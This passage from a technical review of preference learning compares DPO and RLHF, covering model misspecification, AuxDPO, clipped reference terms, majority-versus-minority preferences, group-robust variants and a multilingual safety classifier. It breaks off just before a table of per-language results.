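The proofs rely on a linear approximation that is accurate only when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference policy, but developers often set β to 0.1 or less. In this example, a small β makes DPO's shortfall larger. If β is 0.1 and the data compare only responses 1 and 3, DPO reaches θ = 10 and nearly always gives response 1, for an expected reward of 1, while RLHF would nearly always give response 2, for an expected reward of 2.

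It is harder to say how often real models face such a conflict. A network with billions of weights can usually fit nearly all the labels in a dataset of 60,000 pairs. The problem is probably most serious when a developer trains only a small part of the network.

### When a separate reward model helps

RLHF did better in the example because its reward model could represent the true reward. Shi, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, work out what happens when the reward model, the policy or both are too limited. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and compare the methods by their scores on the RLHF objective, computed with the true reward.

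| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can represent the optimum** | Both methods reach the optimum | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy cannot** | RLHF does at least as well | Either may do better |

For the case where only the policy is too limited, they use essentially the same one-weight policy, with two equally good responses and a bad one. If the rewards are 1, 1 and 0, the comparisons with the bad response push θ equally in opposite directions, so DPO stays at the reference policy for any β. RLHF with β at 0.1 would give one of the good responses almost every time, raising the expected reward from 0.67 to nearly 1. Gopalan and colleagues point out that this example depends on symmetric rewards, and that in their own example DPO makes the policy worse.

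Shi and colleagues prove that online DPO, which trains on fresh samples, can still end up at the same uniform policy, even with a sampler designed to make the DPO gradient resemble that of the RLHF objective.

If the reward model is limited instead of the policy, DPO does better than RLHF. The reward model learns the same score for all three responses, so RLHF stays at the reference policy, while DPO with an unrestricted policy finds the optimum. If the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same rewards, RLHF and ordinary DPO return the same policy. In the earlier example, RLHF would therefore also have reached θ = 0.2 if its reward model had the same restriction as the policy. When they share a restriction like this, online DPO can outperform both methods because it fits the reward on responses that the current policy produces.

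Shi and colleagues argue that the policy usually has the harder task. A reward model only has to score complete responses. The policy has to learn, for each possible next token, a quantity that reflects the reward likely to follow:

$$q^*(y_t)=\beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y_{t+1}\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(y_{t+1})/\beta\big)\Big]$$

At the final token, q\* equals the reward. At every earlier token, it also depends on what the reference policy tends to write next, so it can be complicated even when the reward is simple.

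DPO can need more data than a separate reward model even when the policy can represent the optimum. Consider a task with two-token responses in which the reward for the first token depends on only k of d features. With n comparisons, a reward model fitted by a method that looks for a few relevant features has a squared error of order (k log d)/n, whereas DPO's error is at least of order d/n. If 50 features out of 1,000 matter, the reward model's error is about 345/n and DPO's is at least 1,000/n, ignoring constants. Developers do not normally fit reward models this way, so the practical advantage may be smaller.

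Experiments tested the predictions on GPT-2-large (774 million parameters), using a safety dataset and an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. RLHF beat online DPO when the first half of the policy's layers was frozen and RLHF was given the true scorer. Online DPO won when the policy was unrestricted and only the last block and output layer of the reward model were trained. In a separate test with 1,000 to 9,000 preference pairs, explicit reward models pulled ahead of DPO's implicit reward as the number of pairs fell.

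They also cite larger published experiments as support, but one of these fits their argument poorly. They attribute DPO's win over PPO in the original film-review experiment to a weak reward model, but DPO also beat the version of PPO that used the true classifier as its reward.

### AuxDPO

The large-β formula for RLHF suggests a repair. It depends on the rewards only through the gradient g, so changes to the rewards that don't affect g don't affect the solution. In the three-response example, g is (r₁ − r₂)/3, which stays the same if r₃ changes by any amount or if r₁ and r₂ change by the same amount. Such changes form a *null space*.

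AuxDPO adds a change of this kind, δ, to the implicit reward and fits δ and the weights together. In the example, θ = −0.1 gives implicit rewards of −0.5, 0.5 and 0. Adding δ = (1.5, 1.5, 0) turns these into the true rewards, 1, 2 and 0. With δ added, RLHF's approximate solution fits all the preferences exactly, so the counts no longer matter, as long as the data include at least two of the three pairs.

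On a real dataset, AuxDPO gives every response its own auxiliary variable, which adds 2n variables for n pairs. The loss is

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\sigma\big(m_i+\delta_{w,i}-\delta_{l,i}\big)+\lambda\,\Big\|\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\delta_{w,i}\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{w,i}\mid x_i)+\delta_{l,i}\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_{l,i}\mid x_i)\big)\Big\|^2$$

where m is the usual margin and the gradients are with respect to the weights, taken at the reference policy. Without the second term, the auxiliary variables could fit every label by themselves and the policy would learn nothing. The penalty pushes them towards the null space.

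The proof covers all possible responses, which far outnumber the network's weights. In practice, a dataset contains far fewer responses than the network has weights, so the responses' gradients will usually be linearly independent. The penalty is then exactly zero only if every auxiliary variable is zero. For large models, the implementation applies the penalty one batch at a time and stops the variables from shrinking to zero.

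Gopalan and colleagues compared AuxDPO with DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive on three models and two benchmarks. MMLU-Pro has multiple-choice questions with ten options, and they paired a correct answer with an incorrect one. RewardBench 2 supplies prompts with a better and a worse response. For the in-domain tests, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For the out-of-domain tests, they trained on UltraFeedback. The table shows the percentage change, relative to the base model, in how often the policy gave the better response the higher probability.

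| Model | Benchmark | In-domain: DPO | In-domain: AuxDPO | Out-of-domain: DPO | Out-of-domain: AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | +57.1 | +63.3 | +8.2 | +14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | +56.0 | +66.7 | +14.3 | +32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | +39.6 | +45.8 | +6.3 | +12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | +77.2 | +86.4 | +14.1 | +43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | +53.1 | +61.8 | +11.3 | +22.2 |
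| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | +55.1 | +65.3 | −8.2 | +18.4 |

DPO, IPO and DPO-Positive all made the smallest model worse than its base on out-of-domain RewardBench 2. IPO beat AuxDPO in one setting, out-of-domain MMLU-Pro with the 1B model.

The 8B model also answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself. The base model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, the DPO model got 27.1% and the AuxDPO model 39.3%. Although DPO's overall score rose slightly, its scores fell in five of the ten subjects listed, including history (from 38.1% to 32.6%) and law (from 27.3% to 23.6%). AuxDPO improved on the base model in all ten.

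These results show that AuxDPO worked better, but they don't establish that misspecification is the reason. Training on general instructions can damage knowledge of history or law in other ways, such as forgetting. A more direct test varied how much of the network was trainable. As the theory predicts, AuxDPO did much better than DPO when training was limited to the last block or to a few added weights (a small adapter). But it also led in the table above, where all the weights were trainable and misspecification should matter least.

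### Pairs that the reference policy ranks wrongly

Even a policy that can represent every reward may end up giving a dispreferred response the higher probability. Let ℓ be the log of a policy's probability for the preferred response divided by its probability for the dispreferred one. For the exact RLHF optimum,

$$\ell^*=\ell_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)}{\beta}$$

If the reference policy has ℓ = −3, the reward gap is 1 and β is 1, then ℓ\* is −2, so the optimal policy still makes the dispreferred response 7.4 times as likely as the preferred one. With β at 0.1, ℓ\* would be +7.

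Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that DPO's derivation implicitly assumes ℓ\* is positive for every pair, which requires ℓ_ref to be greater than minus the reward gap divided by β. When the assumption fails, they argue, DPO and RLHF optimise different objectives. The policy can then get stuck with ℓ between ℓ_ref and zero, where the DPO loss has improved but the ranking is still wrong.

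The claim about different objectives is too strong. The derivation works algebraically whatever the sign of ℓ\*, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix. In the example with β = 1, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 73% of people prefer the better response. With unlimited labels, the DPO loss is then lowest at ℓ = −2, the same value that RLHF reaches. Yang and colleagues argue that the DPO loss keeps falling as ℓ grows, but this is the problem described earlier for pairs whose labels all agree, and it arises even when their assumption holds.

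Their point about the ranking is sound, but it applies to the KL-penalised objective itself. Yang and colleagues accept that a wrong ranking can be the optimal trade-off for RLHF. A developer who wants the policy to rank every labelled pair correctly needs a different objective.

For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β at 0.1, they found that 45.5% of pairs violated the assumption. The reward term added only 0.20 to ℓ on average, while ℓ_ref had a standard deviation of 47. That average implies a reward gap of 0.02, or a 50.5% preference, so the reward scores were probably not on the Bradley–Terry scale. But even a reward gap of 1 would add only 10 to ℓ, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 47.

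Much of that spread probably comes from differences in length, since these are log probabilities of whole responses. A reference policy whose total log probabilities were unrelated to quality would misrank about half of all pairs. The 45.5% therefore doesn't mean the model would write the worse answer nearly half the time.

Their repair, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), adds γ times the average ℓ of the labelled pairs to the RLHF objective. After an approximation, this leads to the loss

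$$-\log\sigma\left(m-\gamma\Big[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}+\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big]\right)$$

The policy must therefore exceed an extra margin before a pair's weight declines. The formula cannot work as written for long responses. If both responses in a pair have a probability of 10⁻¹⁹ and γ is 0.25, as in the experiments, the extra margin is 5 × 10¹⁸, so every pair keeps a weight of 1 throughout training. A working implementation presumably measures probability on another scale, such as per token.

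On AlpacaEval 2, CPO had a length-corrected win rate of 26.6%, compared with 25.1% for DPO and 25.9% for SimPO. On Arena-Hard, CPO scored 32.6%, compared with 28.9% for DPO and 30.0% for SimPO. The 90% confidence intervals for CPO and SimPO overlap.

CPO's advantage was much larger when Yang and colleagues damaged the reference policy by fine-tuning it on the dispreferred responses from part of the dataset. They then ran each method on the remaining pairs and measured length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2, using a newer judge than in the main comparison.

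| Share of data used to damage the reference policy | Pairs violating the assumption | DPO | CPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 52.9% | 17.2% | 27.6% |
| 30% | 56.8% | 15.5% | 27.4% |
| 40% | 60.0% | 16.0% | 24.3% |

CPO's lead over DPO grew from 1.5 points to more than 10 while the violation rate rose only from 45.5% to 52.9%, so the violation rate predicts the harm poorly. It seems to matter more that the damaged model had learned to write bad answers and that DPO is designed to keep the policy near its reference. The experiment does not show whether DPO with a smaller β would have recovered as well.

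### Clipping the reference term

Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, study how the DPO gradient weights the same pairs. Suppose again that ℓ_ref is −3 and β is 1. If training raises ℓ to −1, the margin is 2 and the pair's weight in the gradient falls to 0.12, although the policy still ranks the pair wrongly. They call this *premature satisfaction*. A better reference policy reduces the problem only slightly. On UltraFeedback, about 45% of pairs had a negative ℓ_ref even when the reference was a Llama model already trained with SimPO.

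SimPO avoids the problem by dropping the reference policy altogether. Yuan and colleagues instead ignore it only where it ranks a pair wrongly, by replacing ℓ_ref with zero whenever it is negative:

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\ell_\theta-\max(0,\ell_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]\Big)$$

The weight in the example is then 0.73 instead of 0.12. The method is called Hybrid-DPO, or HyPO, but it is unrelated to the earlier HyPO, which adds a KL penalty on fresh samples.

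Training Llama-3-8B with the clipped loss instead of DPO, keeping everything else the same, raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 24.3% to 28.8%. It also raised the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response was more likely than the rejected one, from 55.9% to 60.4%. Adding an SFT term to DPO instead gave a win rate of 26.1% and raised the share of pairs to 56.3%.

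This run used a β of 0.01, so premature satisfaction was much weaker than in the worked example. With that β, the pair above has a weight of 0.495 under DPO and 0.502 under clipping. Clipping makes a noticeable difference only for pairs with a very negative ℓ_ref. When ℓ_ref is −47, for example, it raises the initial weight from 0.50 to 0.62.

Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO, but for a version that also uses a SimPO-trained reference policy and an additional fixed margin. With both additions, the Llama-3-8B score rose to 34.7%, so clipping accounts for less than half of the 10.4-point gain. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the full method scored lower than DPO for both Llama models, by 5.0 points when training began from the base model and by 3.2 points when it began from the instruction-tuned one.

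Yang and colleagues derive a different form of the clipped loss in a second method, E-CPOC, which imposes a minimum value of ℓ on every labelled pair. Rearranging the E-CPOC loss gives the smoothed version of Hybrid-DPO's loss, with the minimum as the clipping threshold. They give no experimental results for E-CPOC, but they tested clipping at zero as a baseline for CPO. It scored 23.9% on AlpacaEval 2 after length correction, against 34.0% for CPO. This result doesn't contradict the finding that clipping improves on DPO, because they report no DPO score from the same judge with an undamaged reference policy.

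Clipping also removes a safeguard against bad labels. If a labeller picked the wrong response and the reference policy correctly favours the other one, DPO's updates weaken once the policy has moved a little towards the label. The clipped loss keeps pushing until the policy favours the wrong response. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that it may amplify severe label noise in this way.

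## People who disagree: majority and minority preferences

The failures in the previous section came from networks that could not represent the true reward, but when people want different things, there may be no single true reward. DPO still fits one, because the Bradley–Terry model treats every label as a noisy comparison based on the same reward.

### A 70/30 split

Suppose 70% of people always prefer response A to response B, and the other 30% always prefer B. Each label comes from a different person, and the dataset does not record who gave it. With unlimited labels, 70% of them favour A, so the DPO loss is lowest when A's margin over B is ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

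At that margin, the two groups' pairs push the policy equally hard in opposite directions. Each minority pair has a weight of 0.7 in the gradient and each majority pair has a weight of 0.3, but there are 70 majority pairs for every 30 minority pairs. Training has lowered the loss on the majority's pairs from 0.69 to 0.36 and raised it on the minority's from 0.69 to 1.20.

The optimal policy raises the odds in the labels to the power 1/β, so a small β makes it far more lopsided than the labels. If 70% of the labels prefer A to B, the reference policy is even and β is 0.1, the odds of A over B are (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,800 to 1. The minority then gets its preferred answer 0.02% of the time, compared with 30% if β were 1. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range of β as 0.01 to 0.1.

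Whether this is a failure depends on the developer's goal. If the goal is to give the answer that most users would choose, producing A nearly every time is acceptable. A developer who wants the model's answers to reflect the range of opinion would want a split close to 70/30. A third goal is to maximise the average reward across people, but that requires knowing how strongly each group feels, which the labels don't record.

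### Strength of feeling

*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) takes average reward as the goal. It divides people into types, each with its own reward function, and assumes that each type's choices follow a Bradley–Terry model based on that function.

In one example, 90% of people give response 1 a reward of 0.5 and response 2 a reward of 1. The other 10% find response 2 offensive and give it −10, but also give response 1 a reward of 0.5. Response 1 therefore has the higher average reward, at 0.5 compared with −0.1. But 56% of the pooled labels favour response 2. If the reference policy gives both responses equal probability and β is 0.1, a policy trained with DPO would produce response 2 in 92% of cases.

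The labels barely reflect how strongly the minority objects. If the 10% gave response 2 a reward of −3 instead of −10, its average reward would rise to 0.6, making it the better response, but the share of labels in its favour would rise only from 56.0% to 56.3%. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can be guaranteed to learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous comparisons.

### The Borda count

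With three or more responses, the result also depends on which responses the developer sampled. The normalised Borda count of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers it to an alternative drawn from the data's own distribution of responses, D:

$$B(y)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[P(y\succ y')\big]$$

Shirali and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, DPO's implicit reward ranks responses in the order of their Borda counts. The reason is visible in the condition for a minimum of the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives, for every response y,

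$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim D}\big[\sigma\big(\hat r(y)-\hat r(y')\big)\big]=B(y)$$

The left side increases with the implicit reward of y, so a response with a higher Borda count has a higher implicit reward. This order matches the order of the true rewards if everyone shares one reward function, but it may not match the order of average rewards if people's reward functions differ.

Suppose two types of people are equally common and have these rewards:

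| Response | Type 1 | Type 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Response 2 has the highest average, and it narrowly beats response 1 in direct comparisons, with 50.2% of the labels. But response 1 does better against response 3, winning 57.5% of comparisons, while response 2 wins 52.0%. This advantage helps response 1 more when response 3 appears more often in the data. If response 3 makes up 2% of the sampled responses and the other two share the rest equally, DPO ranks response 2 first. If response 3 makes up 4%, DPO ranks response 1 first, although nobody's preferences have changed.

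At the point of reversal, the two Borda counts differ by about 0.001 or less, so the policy would hardly change. The distortion is larger when response 3 is common. When all three responses appear equally often, and the reference policy is uniform with β = 0.1, the DPO policy produces response 1 about twice as often as response 2. The policy with the best trade-off between average reward and KL divergence would produce response 2 about 148 times as often as response 1.

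No single reward function fits these labels. The results against response 3 imply that response 1 should beat response 2 about 55% of the time, but it loses more often than it wins. DPO therefore produces a compromise that depends on the counts, as in the weighted projection described earlier, even though the data cover every response and the network has unlimited capacity.

To test whether this happens with real opinions, Shirali and colleagues used 19 Pew Research Center surveys to estimate rewards for groups with different political leanings. In 306 of the 1,519 questions, changing the sampling shares could alter the Borda ranking of the answers, and in 136 it could alter the top answer. In half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to alter the ranking. These figures depend on an assumed model of how survey answers reflect rewards, and they involve no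 language model.

### Lukewarm coffee

Pooling annotators' preferences can also favour a response that no group much likes. Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences*, imagine one annotator who likes iced coffee and another who likes it hot. A model trained on their anonymous comparisons learns to serve lukewarm coffee.

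Dumoulin and colleagues found the same pattern with sentences. One simulated annotator preferred short sentences and the other preferred long ones, and each labelled about half of 32,768 pairs. The trained model wrote medium-length sentences much more often than either annotator would have liked. When a single simulated annotator liked both short and long sentences, the model learned to write both. The loss was related to DPO's but compared length-normalised probabilities without a reference policy. In the coffee example, they managed to separate the two annotators without being told who had labelled each pair, but the same technique failed on the sentences.

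### Preference collapse

*Preference collapse* is the extreme case in which training virtually eliminates a minority preference. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced the term in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They show that RLHF can cause collapse even when the reward model represents people's preferences perfectly, because the flaw is in the objective that the policy maximises.

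Raising β to 1 looks like an easy cure, since it gave a 70/30 split in the first example. But that example had an even reference policy. A larger β also ties the policy more closely to whatever bias the reference policy has. Slocum and colleagues separate the two effects by splitting the KL penalty into an entropy bonus with weight α, which rewards variety, and a penalty with weight β on responses that the reference policy finds unlikely. Their method, Soft Preference Learning, has a DPO-style loss:

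$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\alpha\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Standard DPO is the case where α equals β. Xiao and colleagues' *preference matching* uses only the entropy term, which makes the optimal policy proportional to exp(r). The table shows how often each optimal policy gives answer A when 70% of people prefer it.

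| Objective | Even reference policy | Reference policy favours B by 9 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 99.98% | 99.8% |
| DPO, β = 1 | 70% | 21% |
| Soft Preference Learning, α = 1, β = 0.1 | 70% | 65% |
| Preference matching | 70% | 70% |

*Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025) describes an earlier finding that models trained with RLHF can express only a limited range of political views. The researchers who found this blamed the KL term. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with another divergence of the same family does not remove the bias.

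Researchers used PPO to train models with a version of preference matching that applies only to responses resembling natural language. They measured the KL divergence between the trained policy and the distribution implied by the reward model. For Llama-2-7B, it fell from 2.23 with standard RLHF to 1.57 with preference matching. For the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, it fell from 1.16 to 0.68. A perfect match would be zero, so both models still had much of the mismatch.

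Slocum and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on Anthropic's dialogue data. When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a relative, the DPO model often reused the same name and family relationship. Raising the sampling temperature gave more variety but also produced non-words. Soft Preference Learning gave similar variety with much less damage to the text.

However, it worked best with α between β and 1, and quality fell as α rose further. Slocum and colleagues suggest label noise as one reason. Raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in Anthropic's data, and researchers attribute much of this to random error. Anonymous labels look the same whether a 70/30 split comes from careless labelling or from a real difference in values, but favouring the majority corrects mistakes in the first case and overrides the minority's preferences in the second.

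### Training on the distribution of opinions

In *No Preference Left Behind*, Yao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured what happens to minority pairs during training. They took survey questions about global issues, had GPT-3.5 write a response expressing each possible answer, and built preference pairs in proportion to how people in a given country had answered. The dispreferred response expressed a randomly chosen opinion. They trained GPT-2 Large and Pythia-2.8B.

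Under DPO, margins rose for pairs whose preferred response expressed the most common opinion. For pairs that favoured the least common opinion, margins were negative and kept falling. When two groups label the same two responses in opposite ways, one group's margin is always the negative of the other's, so a correct fit to the pooled labels makes the minority's margin fall. Yao and colleagues conclude that DPO struggles to optimise minority preferences, but the problem lies in the goal of fitting one reward, not in the optimisation.

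Their repair, Group Distributional Preference Optimization (GDPO), has the model state an opinion b before it writes the response. The loss has a part for each step:

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(b\mid x),\,p^*(b\mid x)\big)-\log\pi_\theta(b\mid x)+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y_w\succ y_l\mid x,b)$$

Here p\* is the share of the group that holds each opinion. The first two terms train the model to state opinions in those proportions. The last term is the DPO loss with the opinion added to the prompt, so pairs from people who disagree no longer conflict. The table shows the average distance between the model's distribution of opinions and the survey's, where zero means a perfect match.

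| Country | Model | SFT | DPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | GPT-2 Large | 0.261 | 0.385 | 0.188 |
| United States | Pythia-2.8B | 0.122 | 0.352 | 0.068 |
| Pakistan | GPT-2 Large | 0.263 | 0.370 | 0.187 |
| Pakistan | Pythia-2.8B | 0.126 | 0.328 | 0.083 |
| South Africa | GPT-2 Large | 0.295 | 0.482 | 0.185 |
| South Africa | Pythia-2.8B | 0.137 | 0.386 | 0.087 |

DPO left every model further from the survey than SFT alone did, which fits the amplification of majority preferences in the 70/30 example. GDPO's lead is not very surprising, because its loss contains the target distribution and DPO's does not. When Yao and colleagues trained with the DPO term alone, the distribution of opinions did not improve, so the gain came from the supervised terms. GDPO also had the lowest distance on a second task, in which the model rated a film and then wrote a matching review. GDPO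 needs explicit opinions in the data and a separate model for each group.

*A-IPO* (2025) uses a related idea, modelling the intention behind a request. It reports a win rate of 68.1%, compared with 58.6% for DPO, on REAL-PREF, a test of 231 kinds of intention in culturally sensitive areas such as religion and food. The paper introduced both the method and the test.

### Protecting the worst-off group

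If the dataset records which group each label came from, a developer can train for the group with the highest loss. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, minimise

$$\max_{g}\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi_\theta;D_g)$$

where D_g is the data from group g. (They abbreviate the method to GRPO, but it is unrelated to the reinforcement learning algorithm of that name.) In practice each group has a weight, which grows exponentially with the losses the group has accumulated, and the weight multiplies the gradient of the group's pairs.

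The method also adds the group's name to the prompt. Without the name, the higher of the two groups' losses in the 70/30 example is smallest when the margin is zero. The method would then leave the reference policy's odds unchanged, which satisfies neither group. With the name in the prompt, the policy can give each group its own answer, but only if the user's group is known.

In simulations with two groups, eight possible responses and 300 preference pairs, the robust version of DPO had a lower worst-group loss than both ordinary DPO and a version that gave smaller groups' pairs more weight. Its advantage over the reweighted version was smaller when the groups differed only in size.

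In their language-model test, Ramesh and colleagues compared robust and ordinary versions of IPO, not DPO. They trained Gemma-2B on survey questions from Nigeria (572), Egypt (570), India (376), China (309) and Japan (712). Averaged over five runs, robust IPO had lower worst-group loss and higher worst-group accuracy. The two countries with the worst results were also those whose answers the model ranked least accurately before preference training, so pooling the countries' data was not the original cause. The preferred response in every pair was a country's most popular answer, so the data did not represent minority preferences within each country.

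Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that training for the worst-off group can lower average performance, and that their method helps little when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

### Robustness without group labels

Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, presented at the NeurIPS conference, protect against a change in the population without knowing the groups. Their loss is the worst DPO loss over all data distributions P within a distance ρ of the training data P₀:

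$$\max_{P:\;\mathrm{dist}(P,P_0)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[-\log\sigma(m)\big]$$

According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the version that uses KL distance reweights the existing pairs, while the version that uses Wasserstein distance can move them to nearby pairs. Which pairs count as nearby depends on the chosen measure of similarity.

In the 70/30 example, the KL version with a distance of 0.023 nats allows the minority's share to rise to 40%. The loss is highest at 40%, so the robust policy is the one that DPO would learn from a 60/40 split. The margin falls from 0.85 to 0.41. With β at 0.1, the minority gets its preferred answer 1.7% of the time instead of 0.02%, which is 80 times as often but still rare.

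For a simple class of policies, Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the error in the learned weights shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/4), where n is the number of pairs. Halving the error could therefore take 16 times as much data. In experiments, they trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on labels from one reward model and tested them on different reward objectives. They report that both robust versions consistently beat DPO in these tests, which changed the reward function but did not involve groups of real people.

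Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Robustness for DPO with Applications to Public Health*, object that guarding against every change in the data is too cautious, because the worst case may put its weight on prompts that hardly ever occur. Their method, DPO-PRO, guards only against errors in the preference probability q. If the policy currently favours the first response, the loss replaces q with

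$$\max\big(0,\;q-\sqrt{\rho\,q(1-q)}\big)$$

With ρ at 0.05, DPO-PRO counts a 70% preference as 60% and a 95% preference as 90%. This makes the policy less confident on pairs that divide people, but DPO-PRO treats the disagreement as noise, so the minority's answer gains only because training changes the policy less.

### What RLHF shares, and what is specific to DPO

Most of these problems also affect RLHF, because it trains a single reward model on the same pooled labels. That reward model also ranks responses by Borda count, and a small β amplifies the majority's preference as it does in DPO.

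Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, show that the equivalence is exact for a policy that can represent any distribution. They measure a method's *distortion*, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a parameter s sets how reliably people choose what they prefer. When s is 5, someone whose utility is 1 for one response and 0 for another chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

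If each person supplies one comparison, every method has a distortion of at least about s/2 for some population. When s is 5, the exact bound is 2.5, so even the best method can end up with only 40% of the achievable utility. RLHF and DPO have the same distortion, which can grow exponentially with s under a KL limit. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the lower bound. It looks for a policy that no other policy within the same KL limit would beat in more than half of comparisons. Gölz and colleagues therefore show that part of the harm can be avoided without knowing who gave each label, though not by switching from DPO to ordinary RLHF.

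The limit specific to DPO appears when a developer does know who gave each label. Suppose one person of every type labels each pair. When they all agree, the odds that they chose the first response over the second are the exponential of their summed reward gaps. With two types whose gaps are 2 and −1, both choose the first response 23.7% of the time and both choose the second 8.7% of the time. The ratio is e¹, so the developer can recover the sum of the gaps, 1, and their average, 0.5. Shirali and colleagues turn this into a DPO-style loss that finds the best policy for average reward, but the loss discards every pair on which people disagree, which is 68% of pairs in this example.

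They prove that direct methods cannot avoid this waste. With more than three types, any loss that depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference policy, and that reliably finds the right optimum, must ignore all disagreements. A developer can instead use every label by training a separate reward model for each type and averaging the models' scores, and can then run DPO on pairs relabelled with the average.

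A cheaper correction needs only pairs of labels from the same person. These reveal how much the reward gap varies between people, V, and the predicted preference becomes

$$\sigma(m)+\tfrac12\,\sigma''(m)\,V$$

Disagreement pulls label shares towards 50%, and the extra term accounts for this. In a simulation with three types of people, plain DPO favoured a compromise response, while the corrected version, which is still an approximation, favoured the same responses as the best policy.

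Shirali and colleagues also trained Llama-3-8B on Anthropic's dialogue prompts with three simulated types of user, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The table shows how often each model's ranking of test pairs agreed with the average reward.

| Training labels | Explicit reward model | DPO's implicit reward |
|---|---|---|
| One random user per pair | 89.6% | 67.4% |
| Unanimous labels | 93.9% | 71.7% |

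Accounting for disagreement helped both by 4.3 points. The 22-point gap between them hardly depends on whether disagreement is accounted for, and probably reflects the implicit reward's general weakness at ranking new responses. The unanimous labels were easier to get than they would be in practice, because the researchers resampled the simulated users until the users agreed.

Real data rarely allow such repairs. *Whose Gold?* (2026) notes that few preference datasets with several annotators per item keep each person's label. HelpSteer2 publishes only combined scores. PRISM, which *MixDPO* (2026) uses for its diversity of values, has over 1,500 annotators with demographic details, but no two of them rate the same item.

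A developer without such records can try to infer the groups. One method, EM-DPO, estimates hidden types and a policy for each at the same time, though Shirali and colleagues point out that it lacks guarantees. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) reports the inventors' argument that pairwise labels alone may not be enough to separate the groups, and that people may need to give richer feedback, such as judgements involving three responses.

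## Low-resource languages and dialects: what was measured

Preference data can also favour some languages over others. Most pairs are in English, and so is most of the text that models learn from. Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026), in *AFRILANGTUTOR*, report that the web corpus MADLAD-400 has 1.8 billion English documents, while some African languages have less than 0.01% as many. A language with so little training text is called a *low-resource language*.

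Several studies have published scores by language, and their results conflict on two claims made by critics of DPO: that it damages the languages a model already handles well, and that it fails in low-resource ones.

### A safety classifier and a fall in Chinese

The complaint that DPO relies solely on the sampled pair comes from work on ConsistentGuard, a safety classifier with 3 billion parameters. It reads a conversation, writes out its reasoning and labels the conversation harmful or unharmful. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-3B and 1,000 English examples from four public safety datasets. They fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by a much larger model, DeepSeek V3, and then used reinforcement learning to improve it. At that point it scored 84.9 in English on the ToxicChat benchmark but only 72.9 in Bengali. (These are macro-F1 scores, which take account of both missed cases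 and false alarms and have a maximum of 100.)

To narrow the gap, they translated the examples into French, Chinese, Japanese, Bengali and Hindi with Google Translate, and sampled several outputs in each language. When the model judged an example correctly in one language and wrongly in another, they made the two outputs a preference pair. They used the prompt in the language where the model had failed, and marked the correct output from the other language as preferred.

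In response to their own warning that DPO could harm high-resource languages, Chen and colleagues propose Constrained Alignment Optimization (CAO), which adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(a)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a)\big)$$

The anchor a is a sampled text, made up of the prompt and output from the language where the model had succeeded. The penalty therefore restrains the policy only on that text and, through shared weights, on similar text, although Chen and colleagues call it a global regularisation term.

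The table shows how each method changed the F1 score, compared with the same model before this stage.

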